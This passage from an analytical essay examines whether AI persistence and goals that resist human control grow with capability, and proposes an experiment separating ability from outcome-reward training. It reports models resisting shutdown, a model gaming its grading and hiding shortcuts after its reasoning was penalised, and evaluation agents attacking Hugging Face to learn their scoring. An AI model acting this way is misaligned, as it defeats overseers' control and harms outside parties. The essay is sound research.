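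A model told to shut down partway through a list of questions might continue because it is strongly disposed to finish the task, or because it is confused about which instruction comes first. The gradient form of the thesis requires the proportion of models that resist shutdown to rise with general ability when the instruction to stop is unmistakable. A few resistant models among many compliant ones don't establish that.

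*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports another null result. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. If goals that work against human control rise steadily with capability, we might expect a frontier model in late 2026 to show some sign of them in these tests. But the model may have recognised that it was being tested, or had too little to gain from sabotage.

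The same report describes an accident that makes such results harder to interpret. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Researchers who judged the model's aims by its written reasoning would have concluded that it had improved. Any test of the gradient form therefore has to rely more on what models do, or on their internal states, than on what they write about their intentions.

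The most alarming evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, an aim nobody had assigned them. This fits Christiano's expectation that AIs will come to want reward, and counts against the rival forecast that agents will mostly pursue what people prompt them to pursue. But the incident had no control group, so it doesn't show whether less capable agents in the same position would have tried the same thing and failed, or whether equally capable agents with different training would not have attacked the platform.

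### Whether training supplies the persistence

All this evidence is confounded by training and prompting. Developers sell agents that finish jobs, so they train models to persist, and users prompt them to do the same. In the 2025 study of goal drift, agents kept to their goals substantially better when the instructions were worded more strongly, including a reminder that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". If newer models drift less, that may be because general ability brings persistence with it, or because companies have spent another year rewarding persistence.

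A defender might reply that this is not a confound, because AI was always supposed to acquire goals through training. But the restricted thesis would be much weaker if companies could get the same capability from training that did not reward persistence.

Researchers would have to vary ability and training independently to separate the two explanations. They could start with models of several sizes from one family, with the same design and training text, and give copies of each size different further training. One group would earn rewards for the final results of long projects. Another would work on the same projects but earn rewards only from hour-by-hour human ratings, whatever the outcome. Before anyone tested for goals, the researchers would choose a way to measure general ability on other tasks and apply it to each model.

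They would then give every model projects with unfamiliar obstacles and cancel some of them halfway. They would use neutral instructions in some runs and insistent ones in others. If *g* is general ability and *t* is the amount of training on final results, persistence after a clear cancellation could be modelled as

persistence = *a* + *b·g* + *c·t* + *d·g·t*.

If persistence is convergent, *b* should be positive, because abler models would resist cancellation more even without training on outcomes. If developers instead train it in, *b* should be near zero and *c* positive. A positive *d* would mean that ability amplifies the persistence that training produces. That would be a safety concern, but it would not show that capability requires persistence.

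Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small, medium and large models trained without outcome rewards continue a cancelled project in 2, 6 and 15 per cent of runs. The gradient form would then have passed a test it could have failed. If the rate were instead 2 per cent at every size in that group, but 5, 15 and 40 per cent in the group trained with outcome rewards, the persistence would come from training on outcome rewards, and greater ability would only increase it.

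Even without outcome rewards, a model might learn persistence from human writing, as Soares and the reviewer of Ruthenis's essay both suggested. Researchers could check this by varying how much of the training text describes people pursuing goals, though they could hardly remove all of it and still have a useful model. Outsiders could run a small version of the experiment on open models such as Qwen3. Only the leading developers could run it on models capable enough that defenders expect a large effect, and they would have to train some expensive models in a way that might make them worse products.
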